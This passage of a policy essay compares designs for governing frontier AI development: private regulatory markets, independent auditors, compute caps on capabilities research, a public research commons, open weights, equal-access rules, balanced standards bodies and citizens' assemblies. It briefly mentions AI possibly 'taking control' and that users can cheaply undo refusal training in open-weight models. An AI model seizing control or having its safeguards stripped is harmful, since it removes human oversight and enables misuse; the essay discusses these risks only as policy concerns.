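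Governments may not know enough to write good technical rules or keep them up to date. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed having private regulators do this work. The government would decide on an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license the regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licence of any that were too lenient.

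Competition among regulators could also make them lenient, because a developer would prefer one that was easy to satisfy. Suppose a private regulator has n clients that each bring in the same profit, and would lose them all if the government caught it passing an unsafe model. If it fails the model, it loses only that client. With a probability q of getting caught, honesty pays if

q > 1/n

A regulator with 100 clients would be honest if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of getting caught. With five clients the chance would have to be above 20 per cent, and with two, above 50 per cent. Regulatory markets may therefore work worst at the AI frontier, where there are few developers. The government could help by assigning regulators to developers, since a strict regulator would then keep its clients.

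An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that were required to have their pollution audited. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accuracy.

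Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that exceeded a limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, pay or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, which makes a dishonest AI auditor harder to catch.

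The White House accord looks more like Gujarat's old system, because the companies hire their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with standards for their controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January. These deadlines make the accord more concrete than it was in September, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the whole arrangement as self-regulation. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, which gives a developer more reason to act on a bad result.

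*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move some of that computing power from research on making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. In one of the proposal's illustrations, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

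Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. Buyers would wait longer for better models, as in any slowdown, but this proposal is unusual in that developers would have nearly three times as much computing power to serve them. That should mean looser usage limits and perhaps lower prices.

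A percentage cap could be very hard on newcomers, though. OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so a 15 per cent cap would have left it 261,000 for capabilities research. A start-up with 20,000 chips and no customers yet would need nearly all of them to train its first model, but the cap would leave it only 3,000. Exempting companies below a fixed amount of computing power would solve this, provided that amount was too small to train a dangerous model.

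General rules have the best chance of slowing a race because they cover companies that would never sign an agreement. Opponents can also argue against them in the legislature and challenge them in court. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants oversight to make labs decide in the public interest. A law can require that, though companies would still have an advantage in lobbying over its terms.

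### Public computing and a research commons

Common rules can limit what the leading companies do, but they do not necessarily give anyone an alternative to those companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, therefore proposes a "research commons", in which scientists from different institutions would share large computing resources, advanced models and technical support. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI may be very dangerous, but argues that this is a reason for more researchers to look for its faults. At present, many researchers can work at the frontier only by joining a lab that controls what they may study and publish.

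Konwinski compares this choice with the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open even though telecoms and computing companies could have gained from a closed system. The comparison illustrates well what openness can achieve, but it works less well for cost, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, by Konwinski's own account.

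The US government is building large public supercomputers. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025), Argonne National Laboratory plans a system called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and a smaller one with 10,000. If each Solstice chip did the work of two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's recent designs roughly do, the system would equal 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Scientists in many fields will want time on it, so AI safety researchers would get only a share of it.

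Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, and hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to ideas the labs have overlooked. That may happen, but a commons can be useful for safety without matching those budgets, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A public institution with deep access to the labs' models could be the independent checker the industry lacks, without relying on the labs for business.

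The commons' effect on the race would depend on how it used its resources. Konwinski also calls it a "heavyweight contender", and most results in the race models suggest that another contender could make the race worse. A commons that mainly tested models would add scrutiny without adding another competitor. It would still need some capable models of its own, because researchers can't freely change a closed model or see how its developer trained it.

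Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence from the industry either. CSET describes the new machines as part of a shift from ordinary government purchasing to partnerships with companies. The national laboratory designed Solstice, for example, with Oracle, one of the five large cloud companies. Researchers would be in a stronger position if the laboratory, rather than Oracle, decided who could use it.

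### Open weights

Open-weight models give buyers their best protection against a cartel, but they are also easier to misuse. Developers may train them to refuse harmful requests, but Just Security points out that users can cheaply undo that training. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts, as long as nobody steals the weights.

The open models are also catching up in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that they lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security. Keeping a model closed can therefore give defenders a head start of only a few months. If software makers need a year to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find, closed weights alone won't protect them.

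One compromise is to compare a new model with those attackers can already download. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* supports a rumoured American plan to speed up approval for models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese open ones. Small developers could then release competitive models without long reviews, since blocking those models would do little for safety anyway. The comparison would need to cover specific dangers, because two models with the same overall score might differ greatly in the information they can give about viruses.

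This rule would depend on Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their frontier models. Transformer expected them to stop fairly soon, though Moonshot was still releasing its weights in November. If releases stopped, the standard would stay at the level of the last open model while closed models improved, and buyers would gradually lose their open alternative.

There is a safety argument against concentration. The Open Markets Institute (OMI) warned in a submission to the White House that it can create single points of failure. A hospital that relies on one closed model may have to stop work if the developer withdraws it, as Anthropic had to do with a model in June. If thousands of organisations use the same model, a flaw in it may affect them all.

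### Equal access to closed models

Lawmakers can also make closed models available on fair terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman draw on the law of railways, telecoms and utilities, which often requires a company to treat similar customers alike. They also discuss public options, which are government services offered alongside private ones.

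Equal treatment is harder to define when the seller competes with its customers. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer spends 20 to serve its model and sells access for 30. Suppose a coding tool built on the model has other costs of 15. If the developer sells its own tool for 40, it makes a profit of 5. A rival pays 30 for the model, so its total costs are 45 and it loses 5 at the same price.

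Requiring the developer to charge its own coding division 30 for the model would change little. The coding division would lose 5 on paper, but the model division would gain 10, so the company would still be 5 ahead. The rule would also have to stop the developer from selling its tool for less than 45. Telecoms regulators have used tests like this for years, but the tests depend on reliable cost figures, which are hard to get when the same chips serve customers and train new models.

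Non-discrimination rules would need safety exceptions so that a developer could, for example, refuse a customer who wants to attack computer networks. To keep developers from using safety as a pretext for excluding others, the law could require them to publish their criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Under such a law, the developer behind Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos, would have had to explain why it admitted one security firm and left out another.

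Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI research would be the hardest case. A strict rule would make Anthropic sell its best research tool to competitors on equal terms, which could intensify the race by helping them catch up, but allowing the restriction would protect Anthropic's lead. If the danger is real, a regulator could apply the same limit to Anthropic's own research staff, though the company would strongly resist that.

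Equal-access rules also have a limited effect on prices, because a monopolist can comply by charging everyone the same excessive price. These rules protect customers from unfair treatment, but only another supplier or a price limit would give them a better deal.

### Who writes the standards

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could admit outsiders from the start. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many standards bodies, normally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. On a committee of twelve, developers could hold up to four seats and would need at least three votes from other groups for a majority.

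Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Microsoft and Amazon buy models for their own products, so they might ask to sit as customers even though they also make models and own shares in other developers. Counting them as part of the industry would prevent this.

A balanced committee achieves little if another body can overrule it. In the *Allied Tube* dispute, an expert panel approved plastic conduit, but the steel companies' recruits voted it down at the association's annual meeting. A new AI body would need to protect its final vote as well as its committees.

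Open procedures would also help with antitrust law. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the US competition agencies to judge joint work on safety standards favourably if it remained open and non-discriminatory. However, open procedures take time. The international AI risk-management standard took four to five years, as Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum observed in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A body could move faster by agreeing on short interim standards that expire unless members renew them.

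Even when a seat is free, a charity may not be able to afford to send an expert to two years of meetings. The European Union helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in its standards bodies, although these organisations generally have no vote. California's utilities regulator instead orders companies to pay the costs of groups that have contributed substantially to its decisions, and the companies recover the money from their customers.

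The California system pays groups for useful work rather than attendance, but they have to spend their own money first and may not get it back, so regular funding is better for a small organisation with no savings. In both systems, someone other than the companies should choose whom to pay, because companies may favour the most agreeable critics.

### Citizens' assemblies

Paid representatives still speak for organised groups. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving ordinary people a say over how fast AI develops through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery, give them time to question experts and ask them to vote on recommendations.

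Choosing members by lottery alone can miss small groups. If 2 per cent of a population belongs to a minority, a random sample of 100 people has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from it. Organisers therefore usually balance members by characteristics such as age, sex and region. They also choose the experts and write the questions, which may influence the result more than the lottery does, for example if members are asked how labs should slow down rather than whether they should.

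Ireland's assembly on abortion is one of the clearest cases of a citizens' assembly affecting a major decision. Ninety-nine citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. Of the members who voted on the question, 64 per cent wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Public opinion had already been moving that way, so the result was not entirely due to the assembly. But parliament had promised to respond to the assembly's report, which gave its members a way to influence the decision.

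Assemblies on AI have had less influence so far. During its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, Belgium brought 60 randomly chosen people together for three weekends to discuss AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act, so the panel came too late to affect them.

Another exercise did change a model, though only slightly. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. The statements with broad support had about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own rules, and the company trained an experimental model on those statements. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

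Anthropic set the terms of the exercise and could decide which results to use. The exercise also asked how a model should behave, and a company can give up control over that more easily than over when to release a model. Landemore's assembly would be more independent, but that independence also means no lab or government would have to follow its recommendations. A legislature could solve this by promising in advance to vote on them within a fixed time, though it would have to trust people it hadn't chosen.

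An assembly would also be too slow to judge each new model. It could settle broader questions, such as how much risk the public will accept for faster medical progress, and leave testing models to experts. If members wanted faster development than the labs did, safety advocates would have to accept that answer too.

### The designs compared

The ratings below assume that each design works roughly as its supporters intend. Several of the designs could be combined. For example, a law could require independent audits, auditors could use public computing power to do them, and open models could give buyers an alternative.

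| Design | Reduces the race? | Who has a seat? | Can outsiders see and contest it? | Leaves buyers with alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks under section 708 | Among companies that join | Companies and officials, with others by invitation | Mostly, through notices, comments and transcripts | Depends on the terms |
| General rules with independent auditors | Yes, for every developer covered | Anyone can lobby, but companies have more resources | Yes, if audits are public and courts can review decisions | Yes, if small developers can afford to comply |
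| Cap on computing power for research | Yes, if the law requires it | Depends on who sets the cap | Yes, if companies publish verified figures | Yes, if newcomers are exempt |
| Research commons | Little, and a new contender could intensify it | Researchers from many institutions | Yes, if they publish | A little |
| Open weights | Uncertain | Anyone can use and adapt the model | The model, yes, but nobody can reverse its release | Yes |
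| Non-discrimination rules | No | Regulators, with customers able to complain | Yes, if criteria and reasons are public | Fairer access, but no new supplier |
| Balanced standards body | Only if developers have to follow its standards | Industry and other groups, with funding for those that need it | Yes, if drafts and votes are public | Yes, if the standards don't favour its founders |
| Citizens' assembly | Only if someone acts on its advice | People chosen by lottery | Yes, if its evidence and votes are public | Depends on what it recommends |
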